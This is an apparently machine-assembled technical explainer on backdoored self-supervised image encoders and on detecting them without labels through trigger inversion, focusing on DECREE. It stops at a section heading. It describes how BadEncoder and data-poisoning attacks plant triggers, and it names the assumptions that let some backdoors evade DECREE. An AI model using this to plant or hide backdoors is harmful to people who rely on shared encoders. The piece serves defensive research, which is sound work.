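# Detecting trojaned self-supervised image encoders by reconstructing triggers without labels

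## Backdoors in self-supervised encoders and why ordinary scanners need labels

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other models can use. Similar images should get similar embeddings, so a developer who wants to sort traffic signs or read house numbers can train a small classifier on embeddings instead of a large one on raw pixels. Training an encoder is expensive, so developers often download one. A trojaned encoder is one in which an attacker has planted a backdoor. It treats ordinary images much as a clean encoder would, but it gives any image containing a certain pattern, the trigger, an embedding close to one the attacker chose in advance. Classifiers that rely on the encoder inherit the backdoor, even if they were trained on clean data.

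The two main methods for detecting trojaned encoders before anyone builds on them are DECREE (2023) and SSL-Cleanse (posted in 2023, published in 2024). Both use trigger inversion, a gradient-descent search for a pattern that would activate a backdoor, using only the model and some clean images. The encoder is suspect if an unusually small pattern can activate one. Trigger inversion comes from scanners for ordinary classifiers, but those scanners need class labels, which an encoder does not have.

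### Training an encoder without labels

The usual measure of how alike two embeddings are is cosine similarity. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The lengths of the vectors drop out.

Self-supervised learning trains the encoder on unlabelled images. The algorithms relevant here make two altered copies of each image by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, and adjust the encoder until the copies get similar embeddings. An encoder that gave every image the same embedding would meet this requirement perfectly but be useless. SimCLR, MoCo v2 and BYOL, three widely used algorithms, differ mainly in how they avoid that outcome.

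SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, does it by pushing different images apart. A batch of $N$ images yields $2N$ copies. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

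where $\tau$ is a constant and each $z$ is the output of a small extra network, the projection head, which sits on top of the encoder during training and which the developers discard afterwards. The numerator rewards similarity between the two copies. The denominator penalises similarity to the other $2(N-1)$ copies in the batch, the "negatives". SimCLR benefits from having many negatives, so it wants very large batches: at 8,192 images each pair has 16,382 of them, and Chen and colleagues trained on 32 to 128 of Google's specialised processors.

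MoCo v2 also pushes different images apart but needs fewer computing resources to get its negatives. It draws them from a store of embeddings produced by a second copy of the encoder. That copy's weights are a slow-moving average of the first's, which keeps the stored embeddings consistent with one another. *Improved Baselines with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2020) added SimCLR's projection head and stronger image alterations, and reported better results than SimCLR on an ordinary machine with eight graphics cards. BYOL uses no negatives. In Grill, Strub and colleagues' *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (2020), an "online" network receives one copy of an image and is trained to predict what a "target" network outputs for the other copy. The target network is a slow-moving average of the online one. Because nothing in the loss pushes different images apart, the networks could in principle produce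 the same output for every image. Grill and colleagues never saw this happen in training, and they suspect that the prediction step and the slow averaging together prevent it.

Training of this kind takes a lot of computation (BYOL's standard model took about eight hours on 512 processors), but the resulting encoder can be useful with few labels. With labels for only 1% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, SimCLR put the right class among its top five guesses 85.8% of the time. Encoders circulate because they are hard to make but easy to use, which is also why a bad one could spread widely.

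### How the backdoor reaches a classifier

The developer usually leaves the encoder's weights unchanged, runs labelled images through it and trains a classifier on the resulting embeddings. This downstream classifier receives only embeddings, not the images, and learns that embeddings in one region mean "truck" and those in another mean "ship". If the encoder maps every image with the trigger to the truck region, the classifier will label those images "truck", as it was trained to do for any embedding in that region. An auditor could examine the classifier's training data thoroughly and find nothing wrong, because the backdoor is in the encoder.

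Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, gave the best-known demonstration. Their attacker controls training: either a dishonest provider, or a third party who takes a clean encoder, alters it and republishes it. The attacker picks a target image, say a photograph of a truck, and adjusts the clean encoder towards three objectives at once:

- images with the trigger should get embeddings close to that of the target image;
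- the target image should keep roughly the embedding it had in the clean encoder, so that a downstream classifier still recognises it as a truck;
- ordinary images should keep their embeddings too, so that nobody notices a loss of accuracy.

The attack was first tested on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. A downstream classifier for STL-10, another ten-class set of photographs, assigned 99.73% of triggered images to the attacker's class, a share known as the attack success rate. With the clean encoder the rate was 10.38%, about what chance would give with ten classes. Accuracy on ordinary images was 76.18% with the backdoored encoder and 76.14% with the clean one. The attack also worked on two encoders in real use, one from Google and OpenAI's CLIP, with success rates of at least 98.9%.

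In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Jia and colleagues repeated the attack with two other truck photographs as targets, and the success rate fell to 11.64% and 0.23%. The downstream classifier had misclassified those two photographs, so it also rarely classified images with similar embeddings as trucks. The attacker links a trigger to a place in the embedding space, but a classifier that someone else trains later determines which class, if any, that place belongs to.

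Other attackers have no access to training at all. *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Saha, Tejankar and colleagues, 2021) describes an attacker who releases altered images onto the public web and waits for someone's data-collection script to pick them up. This attacker does not need to know the encoder's architecture or training settings. Looking through the images is hardly practical as a defence, since Saha and colleagues note that inspecting a huge unlabelled collection costs about as much as labelling it, and self-supervised learning exists to avoid that expense. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) call such attacks "training-agnostic" and consider them much harder to spot than BadEncoder. They designed their detector around two such attacks, SSL-Backdoor and CTRL.

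### Trigger inversion when there are labels

The reference method for ordinary classifiers is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which treats a backdoor as a shortcut into the target class. In a clean classifier, it takes a fairly large change to make images of every kind come out as, say, class 7. If class 7 is the target of a backdoor, the trigger alone is enough, and the trigger is small because the attacker wanted it to go unnoticed. A defender can therefore measure, for each class, the smallest change that makes the classifier assign all images to it, and look for a class where that change is suspiciously small.

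The search optimises two things. The mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how far that pixel is replaced; the pattern $\Delta$ holds the colours that replace it. Stamping them on an image $x$ gives

$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\Delta.$$

For a candidate class $y$ and a classifier $f$, Neural Cleanse then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y, f(x')\big) + \lambda \,\|m\|_1$$

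over a set of clean images. The first term is the classification error, which is low when stamped images come out as $y$. The second is a size penalty, the sum of the mask's values. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images end up in class $y$, and within that constraint the mask shrinks as far as it can. Then they start again with the next class. A model with 43 classes yields 43 masks and 43 patterns.

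What remains is to decide whether the smallest mask is abnormally small. Writing $s_i$ for the size of the mask for class $i$ and $s$ for the whole list of sizes, the anomaly index is

$$\frac{|s_i - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \mathrm{median}\big(|s - \mathrm{median}(s)|\big)}.$$

The denominator is the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values don't distort much. The factor 1.4826 puts it on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data. Neural Cleanse flags any class whose index exceeds 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median. In one infected traffic-sign classifier, the median mask size was 64.5, the scaled deviation was 13.2 and the smallest mask was 16.1, which gives an index of 3.65.

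In the 2019 tests, all six infected models scored above 3, and their clean counterparts all scored below 2. The method was less precise at identifying the target class. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 people, it flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one. It was also slow for models with many classes. At 14.6 seconds per class, scanning the face-recognition model took 5.2 hours, though a shortcut reduced the time by three quarters.

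Ordinary scanners use labels in two ways. First, a label gives each search a target, such as making every input come out as class 7, that gradient descent can optimize for. Second, the other labels provide a comparison group. A mask of size 16 is suspicious only because the other 42 are mostly around 64. An encoder outputs an embedding and has no classes, so a defender scanning it has neither a target nor a comparison group.

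### Scanning a downstream classifier instead

A defender could get labels back by training a classifier on top of the suspect encoder, then run Neural Cleanse on that classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* as the motivating test for DECREE. They took an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 and trojaned it, using as the target an image of the digit one from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They then trained three classifiers on the encoder, for SVHN, STL-10 and the traffic signs of GTSRB. They scanned each with Neural Cleanse and with ABS, which scores a classifier by how often its best reconstructed trigger succeeds and flags scores above 0.88.

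Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test on encoders poisoned through their training images, with "airplane" as the target class. The table shows both sets of results.

| Trojaned encoder | Downstream task | Target among its classes? | Neural Cleanse (alarm above 2) | ABS (alarm above 0.88) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit-one target (Feng and colleagues) | SVHN | yes | 2.18 | 1.00 |
| | STL-10 | no | 1.23 | 0.44 |
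| | GTSRB | no | 1.49 | 0.36 |
| SSL-Backdoor (Zheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | yes | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| | STL-10 | yes | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| | GTSRB | no | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL (Zheng and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | yes | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| | STL-10 | yes | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| | GTSRB | no | 1.16 | 0.37 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a defender who scans downstream classifiers must already know the attacker's target. All three of their rows use the same backdoored encoder, yet the scanners find the backdoor only through the classifier that has a class for the digit one. A defender who tested with animals and vehicles, or with traffic signs, would have judged the encoder clean. There are more possible downstream tasks than anyone could try, and each one needs its own labelled data, which may be private. Training each classifier also takes time. The SVHN classifier took an hour to train, and the scan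 then took about five minutes.

It is not entirely clear why the other two classifiers look clean. The readings show no sign of the small mask that Neural Cleanse looks for, even though a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles must still assign the digit's embedding to some class. Triggered images might be expected to be assigned to that class too, which would produce such a mask. The test covers only one encoder, with no clean encoder for comparison, so it shows that the scanners fail in that case but doesn't explain why.

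Scanners can also miss a trojaned encoder when the downstream task includes the target class. STL-10 includes airplanes, yet both scanners missed the SSL-Backdoor encoder on that task, and they barely caught it on CIFAR-10. They missed the CTRL encoder on every task. When Jia and colleagues tested BadEncoder in 2021, the Neural Cleanse index fell below the cut-off on all three tasks they attacked (1.940 on GTSRB, 1.340 on SVHN and 1.251 on STL-10), even though each task contained its target. The SVHN figure is hard to reconcile with the 2.18 that Feng and colleagues report for what looks like nearly the same set-up. They also tested several trojaned encoders with the target again in SVHN, and Neural Cleanse missed only one while ABS missed none, which favours the higher figure. The index for such classifiers is probably close to 2, so small differences in training can move it above or below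 the cut-off. In any case, downstream scanning is unreliable even when the defender guesses the target's task correctly, and in these tests it failed every time the target was absent.

One common use of encoders, zero-shot classification, has no downstream classifier to scan. CLIP comes with a second encoder, for text, trained so that a photograph and its caption get similar embeddings. To classify an image, the user writes one caption per class ("a photo of a truck", "a photo of a ship"), embeds them all and picks the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. This requires no labelled images or further training. BadEncoder also works in this setting, with a success rate of 99.96% on STL-10. A fixed list of captions behaves like a classifier, so a defender could in principle run a search against each caption, and Feng and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call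 existing scanners inapplicable. But the defender would have to write the list, and would again have to guess the target.

Another approach learns from examples instead of using inversion. MNTD, a scanner originally developed for classifiers, trains a "meta-classifier" to tell clean models from trojaned ones by their outputs on chosen inputs. Jia and colleagues adapted it to encoders, trained it on 200 clean and 200 trojaned examples, and tested it on six new encoders. Its average accuracy was 0.52, compared with 0.5 for guessing. They say more examples might help. Feng and colleagues doubt that anyone would train that many encoders, because the full method needs 2,048 of each kind and making a single trojaned encoder by contrastive training can take 48 hours.

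### What the defender has to work with

The detectors that inspect the encoder itself therefore have less information than Neural Cleanse does. The defender has some unlabelled images and the encoder's weights, so she can run images through the encoder and compute gradients. Feng and colleagues assume she has less than a tenth of the encoder's training data or, failing that, a shadow dataset of unlabelled images from another source. Zheng and colleagues assume much the same. (A defender with all of the training data could train a clean encoder herself and would not need to scan this one.) The defender does not know the trigger, the target or the tasks people will use the encoder for, and she may not even know whether there is a backdoor. DECREE also assumes that the trigger is a fixed pattern that works on any image, like the white square in the BadEncoder experiments.

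## DECREE: searching for the smallest pattern that makes all images look alike

BadEncoder and similar attacks train the encoder to give every image with the trigger nearly the same embedding. Feng and colleagues built DECREE around this similarity, which a defender can check for without having labels or knowing the attacker's target.

### What a trigger does to embeddings

Feng and colleagues first measured the effect with a known trigger. They took 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images and two encoders trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and one trojaned, and computed the average cosine similarity among the images' embeddings.

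| Encoder | Images without the trigger | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2193 | 0.2922 |
| Trojaned | 0.2442 | 0.9904 |

A cosine similarity of 0.22 corresponds to an angle of about 77 degrees, so two ordinary images usually get quite different embeddings. Images of the same class tend to be closer, because embeddings cluster by class even though the training used no labels. On the clean encoder, the trigger raises the average similarity a little, as expected when every image contains the same square. On the trojaned encoder, it raises the average to 0.99, an angle of about 8 degrees. Different images that carry the same pattern then get almost the same embedding, which is called embedding collapse.

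Without the trigger, the two encoders differ by only 0.025, so running ordinary images through the trojaned encoder would give a defender very little evidence of the trojan. The collapse appears only when the images contain the trigger or a pattern that works like it, and the defender has to find that pattern herself.

Feng and colleagues call the small region where triggered embeddings gather the "dense area". In their plots of the trojaned encoder's embedding space, it lies in the middle of the clusters of ordinary images. This is plausible, since the attacker's target is itself an ordinary image and the triggered images gather around its embedding. The detector depends on an observation drawn from these plots, that in a trojaned encoder a small change to the images is enough to push them all into the dense area. A clean encoder has no such area and its embeddings are scattered, so it takes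 a much larger change to bring them together.

DECREE measures how much of an image has to change, in pixels, before its embedding reaches the dense area. In a trojaned encoder, a small patch is enough because the attacker trained the encoder to respond strongly to one. The dense area could therefore be "close" in pixels and still be far from every cluster in the embedding space. Plots of that space can also distort distances, because they flatten embeddings with many dimensions onto a page.

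### The search

Like Neural Cleanse, DECREE optimises a mask and a pattern. If $x_{i,j,c}$ is the value of colour channel $c$ at row $i$ and column $j$ of an image, the stamped image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = m_{i,j}\,x_{i,j,c} + (1-m_{i,j})\,t_{i,j,c}.$$

The mask $m$ applies equally to all three colour channels, while the pattern $t$ has a separate value for each. The equation is the same as Neural Cleanse's except that the mask is reversed, which causes a problem later. Here, a mask value of 1 keeps the original pixel and a value of 0 replaces it.

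The search starts from a random mask and pattern. It stamps them on a batch of clean images, runs the results through the encoder $E$ and compares the embeddings in pairs. For images $p$ and $q$ the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{p,q} = -\cos\big(E(x'_p),\,E(x'_q)\big),$$

and for a batch of $N$ images it is the average over all pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{p,\,q}\mathcal{L}_{p,q}.$$

The minus sign turns high similarity into low loss. If the embeddings of all the stamped images point the same way, $\mathcal{L}$ is −1. The sum also pairs each image with itself, which always contributes −1. But Feng and colleagues used batches of 128, so these pairs make up less than 1% of the total.

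There is a simpler way to write this loss. Let $u_p$ be the embedding of stamped image $p$ divided by its own length, so that only its direction remains. Then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\Big\|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}u_p\Big\|^2.$$

The average of the embeddings is short when they point in many directions, because they largely cancel out, and has a length close to 1 when they point in nearly the same direction. The formula doesn't specify which direction, so the search can lower the loss by aligning the embeddings in any direction.

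DECREE then looks for the smallest trigger that satisfies

$$\mathcal{L} < \beta, \qquad \beta = -0.99.$$

In other words, the average similarity among stamped images has to exceed 0.99. The real trigger in the table above only just meets this strict requirement, at 0.9904. When the planted trigger meets it, a perfect search for the smallest pattern that collapses the embeddings would always return one at least as small as the planted trigger, because the planted trigger is one of the candidates.

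A clean encoder's embeddings are guaranteed to collapse only when the pattern replaces every pixel. All the stamped images are then the same picture, so any encoder, clean or trojaned, gives them the same embedding and $\mathcal{L}$ is exactly −1. The evidence for a backdoor is therefore how small the pattern can get, not whether one exists. A larger pattern leaves less of the original images to tell them apart and gives the search more pixels to work with, and at some point even a clean encoder's embeddings collapse. For one clean CIFAR-10 encoder in the DECREE experiments, the search ended with a mask equivalent to replacing about 158 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

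The defender needs some images, and Feng and colleagues used 1,000. They argue that the source of the images doesn't matter much, because the attack ties the trigger to the target embedding whatever else is in the picture. This is a fair argument for trojaned encoders, but it is weaker for clean ones, where the size of the smallest pattern depends on how far apart the images' embeddings are to begin with. If the images were all very similar, their embeddings would already be close together, and the defender could get a small pattern from a clean encoder.

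### Which way the mask counts

The paper writes the optimisation problem as

$$\min \|m\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L} < \beta,$$

where $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask's values. This can't be what Feng and colleagues mean. In their stamping equation, a mask value of 0 replaces the pixel, so the smallest possible mask, with zeros everywhere, replaces the entire image. As the previous section showed, that pattern collapses the embeddings of every encoder. Taken literally, the search would return it each time with a norm of 0, and DECREE would flag every encoder as trojaned.

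The quantity to minimise must be the amount of the image that the trigger replaces. Writing $a = 1 - m$ for that, the problem becomes

$$\min \|a\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathcal{L} < \beta.$$

The paper's numbers fit this version. Feng and colleagues report that the planted trigger, a white square of 10 by 10 pixels, has an L1-norm of 300, which is 100 replaced pixels times three colour channels. Counting the pixels the mask keeps would have given 2,772.

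The slip probably came from combining two conventions, as the DECREE paper seems to have kept the objective from Neural Cleanse but reversed the stamping equation. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) credit the original Neural Cleanse code as one of their inspirations in *DECREE*, the paper's code repository. In the Neural Cleanse inversion file, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), a mask value of 1 replaces the pixel, so minimising the mask's norm does shrink the trigger.

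Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) make the correction explicit in *Poison-then-Hide*, where they independently reimplemented DECREE to test it on their own encoders. They optimise a "keep-mask" $m$, as in the DECREE paper's stamping equation, but penalise the size of a separate trigger mask, $a = 1 - m$.

### Balancing similarity against size

Gradient descent lowers a single number, so the code has to combine the two goals, high similarity and a small trigger, into one loss. The paper doesn't describe how DECREE does this, but the method probably resembles Neural Cleanse's. DECREE's repository credits the Neural Cleanse code, and its similarity constraint serves the same purpose as Neural Cleanse's requirement that more than 99% of stamped images be classified as the chosen class.

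Wang's code adjusts the weight on the size penalty (the "cost") during the search. With the default settings, the weight starts at zero, so the mask can be any size at first. Once the pattern has succeeded on at least 99% of images for ten steps in a row, the code switches the penalty on. After every further ten successful steps in a row, it multiplies the weight by 1.5, which pushes the mask to shrink. After ten failed steps in a row, it divides the weight by about 1.84, which lets the mask grow again. The code returns the smallest mask that met the 99% requirement at any point in the search. To apply the same scheme to an encoder, one would replace the success rate with the average similarity of the stamped images.

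Jin and colleagues use a simpler method with fixed weights. Their loss is

$$\mathrm{PL}^1 + 10\cdot\max(0,\;\mathcal{L}-\beta) + 0.001\cdot\mathrm{TV}(m),$$

where $\mathrm{PL}^1$ is the share of the image that the trigger replaces. The middle term is zero when the constraint holds and grows in proportion to the shortfall when it doesn't. The last term, total variation, measures how much neighbouring mask values differ, and gives a slight preference to compact patterns over scattered dots. They run 400 steps of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent.

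The similarity term dominates at the start of such a search. Ordinary images with an average similarity of 0.22 incur a penalty of about 7.7, whereas replacing the entire image adds only 1 to the loss, so the search does best to collapse the embeddings first and reduce the number of changed pixels afterwards. Near the end, however, the fixed weight makes the constraint somewhat soft. An average similarity of 0.98 instead of 0.99 adds 0.1 to the loss, as much as replacing another tenth of the image. If raising the similarity from 0.98 to 0.99 requires replacing more than another tenth of the image, the loss is lower when the search stops short, and the resulting pattern is smaller than any that meets the constraint.

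This is more likely to happen with a clean encoder, where making images look alike takes a larger pattern, and it would make the encoder look more suspicious than it should. Wang's approach avoids the problem because it only saves masks that meet the requirement. Two implementations of DECREE could therefore give different readings for the same encoder, which could change the verdict because it depends on a fixed cut-off.

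Neither method is certain to find the smallest pattern. Gradient descent can get stuck, and its result may depend on the starting point and settings. An example command in *Supported Tasks*, part of the documentation for the backdoor research toolkit BackdoorMBTI, runs DECREE on a CLIP encoder with a random starting mask, a learning rate of 0.5 and batches of 32 images. Jin and colleagues use learning rates of 0.1 for the pattern and 0.05 for the mask. The size of the pattern found is best understood as an upper limit, because a smaller pattern might also be enough.

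In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, they planted a trigger with an L1-norm of 1,728 in an encoder that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. The search returned a pattern with an L1-norm of 7,932, more than four times as large. Either the search missed a much smaller solution or the planted trigger didn't quite reach an average similarity of 0.99 on that encoder. The recovered pattern was still small enough for DECREE to classify the encoder as trojaned.

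### The PL1-norm and the cut-off

The norm of a trigger depends on the size of the image, so a norm of 1,000 would be large for a CIFAR-10 picture and tiny for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. DECREE therefore divides it by the largest norm that any input to the encoder could have:

$$\mathrm{PL}^1(E) = \frac{\|\tilde{m}\|_1}{\|\hat{x}\|_1}.$$

Here $\tilde{m}$ is the inverted trigger and $\hat{x}$ is the input with the largest possible L1-norm. If colour values run from 0 to 1, that input is an all-white image, and its norm is the number of colour values it contains. Feng and colleagues call the ratio the proportionate L1-norm, or PL1-norm. It runs from 0 for no trigger to 1 for a trigger that replaces the whole image, and DECREE flags an encoder as trojaned if the ratio is below 0.1.

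A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, which makes 3,072 values. Feng and colleagues ran the search on five encoders that they had trojaned with the white square, and the inverted triggers had an average norm of 113.99. This gives

$$\frac{113.99}{3{,}072} \approx 0.037,$$

well below 0.1. Dividing 113.99 by the three channels shows that the trigger amounts to 38 fully replaced pixels. The mask can also replace pixels partially, so the actual trigger might be 76 pixels at half strength. The cut-off corresponds to a norm of 307.2, or about 102 fully replaced pixels. For the clean encoder mentioned earlier, the norm was 472.7 and the ratio 0.154.

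(The three channels have to appear in both halves of the fraction. The mask itself has only one value per pixel, and if the numerator added up just those 1,024 values while the denominator had 3,072, no trigger could score above a third. Jin and colleagues count pixels in both places, which comes to the same thing as counting all the channels in both.)

The cut-off is very close to the size of the trigger in these experiments. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels has a PL1-norm of 300 / 3,072, or 0.098, so the planted trigger would fall just below the cut-off. The inverted triggers are only 38% as large. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the encoder learning only part of the trigger's features, so that a fragment of the square is enough to activate the backdoor. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, the same cut-off corresponds to about 5,000 pixels, or a patch of roughly 71 by 71, which is much larger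 than the planted trigger of 24 by 24.

Feng and colleagues defend the 0.1 cut-off by arguing that a trigger covering more than a fifth of the image would be too conspicuous to be useful to an attacker, and that the inverted version of anything smaller should come out below 0.1. This suggests the cut-off is high enough to catch encoders trojaned with patch triggers. Only tests on clean encoders can show whether it is also low enough to avoid flagging them, because the method doesn't guarantee that a clean encoder needs a tenth of the image to collapse. The amount could well vary with the encoder's architecture, its training algorithm and the images the defender uses.

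DECREE produces one number per encoder, so it can't compare classes within a model as the anomaly index does. That number has to be compared with numbers already measured for other encoders. Feng and colleagues describe the output as an estimated probability that the encoder has a backdoor, but the formula can only return 1 or 0, so readings of 0.099 and 0.01 get the same answer.

### Why one search is enough, and what it assumes

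DECREE searches for a small trigger that moves the embeddings of all images to the same place, wherever that is. If the attacker trained the encoder to map triggered images to the embedding of a truck, moving images there is the easiest way to make their embeddings alike, so the search should find that embedding without being given the target. One search therefore replaces a separate search for each class and covers every possible target, including targets outside any downstream task the defender would have considered. It takes well under a minute on a small encoder.

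DECREE detects that some small pattern collapses the embeddings, but it doesn't identify the attacker's target class. The inverted trigger may not look exactly like the planted one, though Feng and colleagues say detection doesn't require an exact match. If an encoder contained two backdoors, a single search would probably find only the one that was easier to activate, which would still be enough to reject the encoder.

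The search also relies on the trigger being fixed, because it uses one mask and one pattern for every image. A trigger that changes with the image it is added to would have no single pattern to recover.

The constraint also strictly requires the trigger to work on images of all classes. Suppose a pattern gives 127 images in a batch of 128 the same embedding, but the remaining image keeps its usual similarity of about 0.22 to the rest. The average similarity is then 0.988, which fails the test. By the same arithmetic, a backdoor that affected only one class in ten would raise the average from 0.22 to just 0.23 or so. The search would have to keep enlarging the pattern until it also gave images from the other nine classes that same embedding, and the encoder would end up with a reading much like a clean one's.

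DECREE also assumes that the trigger resembles a patch. The size penalty suits patches because they replace only a few pixels, whereas a trigger spread over the whole image is penalized for every pixel it changes. If an attacker blends a fixed picture into each image at 20% strength, the mask is 0.2 everywhere and the PL1-norm is 0.2, twice the cut-off. A much fainter blend would fall below the cut-off, so in principle the search could detect some blended triggers. Other changes, such as a slight warping of the image, don't correspond to any fixed mask and pattern, so the search can't reproduce them.

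DECREE's most important assumption is that a trojaned encoder gives triggered images nearly identical embeddings. An attack can succeed without this, because the downstream classifier only has to assign triggered images to the attacker's target class, and a class usually occupies a fairly broad region of the embedding space. Triggered images could be spread out within that region and the classifier would still label them all "truck". BadEncoder produces a much tighter group because its training objective pulls triggered images towards a single embedding. An attack that works through poisoned training images has no such direct control, and may leave its triggered images too loosely grouped for DECREE's search, which requires an average similarity of 0.99.

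## DECREE tested on 444 encoders

In 2023, Feng and colleagues tested DECREE mainly on attacks that make an encoder give triggered images very similar embeddings. DECREE detected 330 of the 333 trojaned encoders in the study, which also included 111 clean ones. How far this result applies to other backdoors depends on how they chose the trojaned encoders.

### The encoders and the targets

Of the 444 encoders, 300 are small ones trained on CIFAR-10. The others take images of 224 by 224 pixels and were trained on ImageNet or on CLIP's 400 million image-caption pairs. All of them are ResNets, a standard family of image networks, with 18, 34 or 50 layers. CLIP's training data isn't public, so Feng and colleagues downloaded a finished CLIP encoder and trained it further on ImageNet with SimCLR. The CLIP encoders in the study therefore seem to share a starting point, so a dozen of them provide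 less independent evidence than a dozen trained from scratch.

Each group of clean encoders has three trojaned groups of the same size, one for each target. The targets are a "priority" traffic sign from GTSRB, the digit one from SVHN and a truck from STL-10. In most groups the target is a picture, and Feng and colleagues planted the backdoor with BadEncoder's published code. In one CLIP group the target is text. The attacker links the trigger to captions such as "a photo of a truck", so a zero-shot classifier matches any triggered image to the word "truck". Carlini and Terzis (2021) introduced this attack in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* but did not release their code, so Feng and colleagues reimplemented the attack from the paper's description. The trigger is always a white square in the lower right corner, 10 by 10 pixels on the small images and 24 by 24 on the large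 ones.

### Which trojaned encoders qualified

Among backdoored encoders, the study includes only those whose attack worked well. When the target was an image, the attack had to succeed on at least 99% of triggered images in a downstream classifier for the target's dataset, and that classifier had to be more than 70% accurate on ordinary images.

For text targets, Feng and colleagues used a measure from Carlini and Terzis called the backdoor z-score, and required it to exceed 2.5. It compares how similar the embeddings of two random images are with and without the trigger. If $u$ and $v$ are random images, $u'$ and $v'$ are the same images with the trigger, and $f$ is the encoder, the score is

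$$z = \frac{\mathrm{mean}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f(u'),f(v'))\big] - \mathrm{mean}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f(u),f(v))\big]}{\mathrm{sd}\big[\mathrm{sim}(f(u),f(v))\big]}.$$

(The 2021 paper prints the variance in the denominator, but its numbers only make sense with the standard deviation.)

This is nearly the property that DECREE tests for. Both the z-score and DECREE's constraint measure how similar the encoder's embeddings of triggered images are, so the rule for text targets selects encoders partly by whether they satisfy the detector's main assumption. But the rule is much looser than DECREE's constraint. In one backdoored encoder that Carlini and Terzis describe, the average similarity is about 0.1 between ordinary images and 0.78 between triggered ones, a gap of five standard deviations. On that encoder, a score of 2.5 would correspond to an average similarity of only about 0.44, whereas DECREE's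 search has to reach 0.99.

The rule for text targets is probably also looser than the 99% rule for image targets. At the poisoning level that produced the 0.78 similarity, Carlini and Terzis's attack on zero-shot classifiers succeeded about half the time, so an encoder could score well above 2.5 even if its backdoor often fails.

### What DECREE caught

The table gives the results for each group, with the three targets combined. The last two columns show the PL1-norm of one clean and one trojaned encoder that Feng and colleagues give as examples. DECREE flags an encoder as trojaned if its PL1-norm is below 0.1.

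| Training data and target | Architecture | Clean encoders | Trojaned encoders | Trojaned encoders caught | Example clean reading | Example trojaned reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, image | ResNet-18 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 0.154 | 0.047 |
| CIFAR-10, image | ResNet-34 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| CIFAR-10, image | ResNet-50 | 15 | 45 | 45 | 0.191 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet, image | ResNet-50 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 0.111 | 0.053 |
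| CLIP, image | ResNet-50 | 12 | 36 | 36 | 0.167 | 0.054 |
| CLIP, text | ResNet-50 | 12 | 36 | 33 | 0.167 | 0.054 |

DECREE detected all 297 trojaned encoders with image targets. It missed three trojaned encoders, all of which had captions containing the word "one" as their target. In that setting, it detected the other nine trojaned encoders and correctly classified the 12 clean ones, for an accuracy of 87.5% (21 of 24). Across the whole study, it wrongly flagged two clean encoders.

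The example clean encoders in the two CLIP rows have the same L1-norm, 25,205.1, so they are almost certainly the same encoder. If the two groups share all their clean encoders, the study has 99 distinct clean encoders instead of 111.

These counts depend on the cut-off of 0.1, but Feng and colleagues also report the area under the ROC curve, which doesn't depend on any single cut-off. The curve plots the share of trojaned encoders caught against the share of clean encoders wrongly flagged at every possible cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned encoder has a smaller reading than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. DECREE's area was 0.998 for all encoders together. The study has 36,963 possible pairs of one trojaned and one clean encoder, so this area means that the clean encoder has the smaller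 reading in only about 74 of them.

For the CLIP encoders alone the area was 1.000. The three missed encoders therefore had smaller readings than every clean CLIP encoder, and DECREE missed them only because those readings were above the 0.1 cut-off. Feng and colleagues point out that a slightly higher cut-off would have caught them. Using one for CLIP would be reasonable, since a defender normally knows which kind of encoder she has. But she would need to confirm it on fresh encoders, because it was chosen after seeing the results. Raising the cut-off for all encoders would be riskier, because a cut-off of 0.12 would flag two of the clean encoders in the table, the ResNet-34 one at 0.118 and the ImageNet one at 0.111.

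The inverted triggers also provide some evidence that the search finds the planted backdoor rather than an unrelated weakness. On trojaned encoders, the changed pixels tend to gather in the lower right, where the white square was, while on clean encoders they are scattered over the whole image. The PL1-norm doesn't capture this difference because it measures only how much of the image changes, so a person could get extra information about a borderline case by looking at the inverted trigger.

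In a later test on CLIP, *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that inverted triggers were about ten times smaller on backdoored models than on a clean one. In the CLIP examples above, they were about three times smaller.

### Why text targets give a weaker signal

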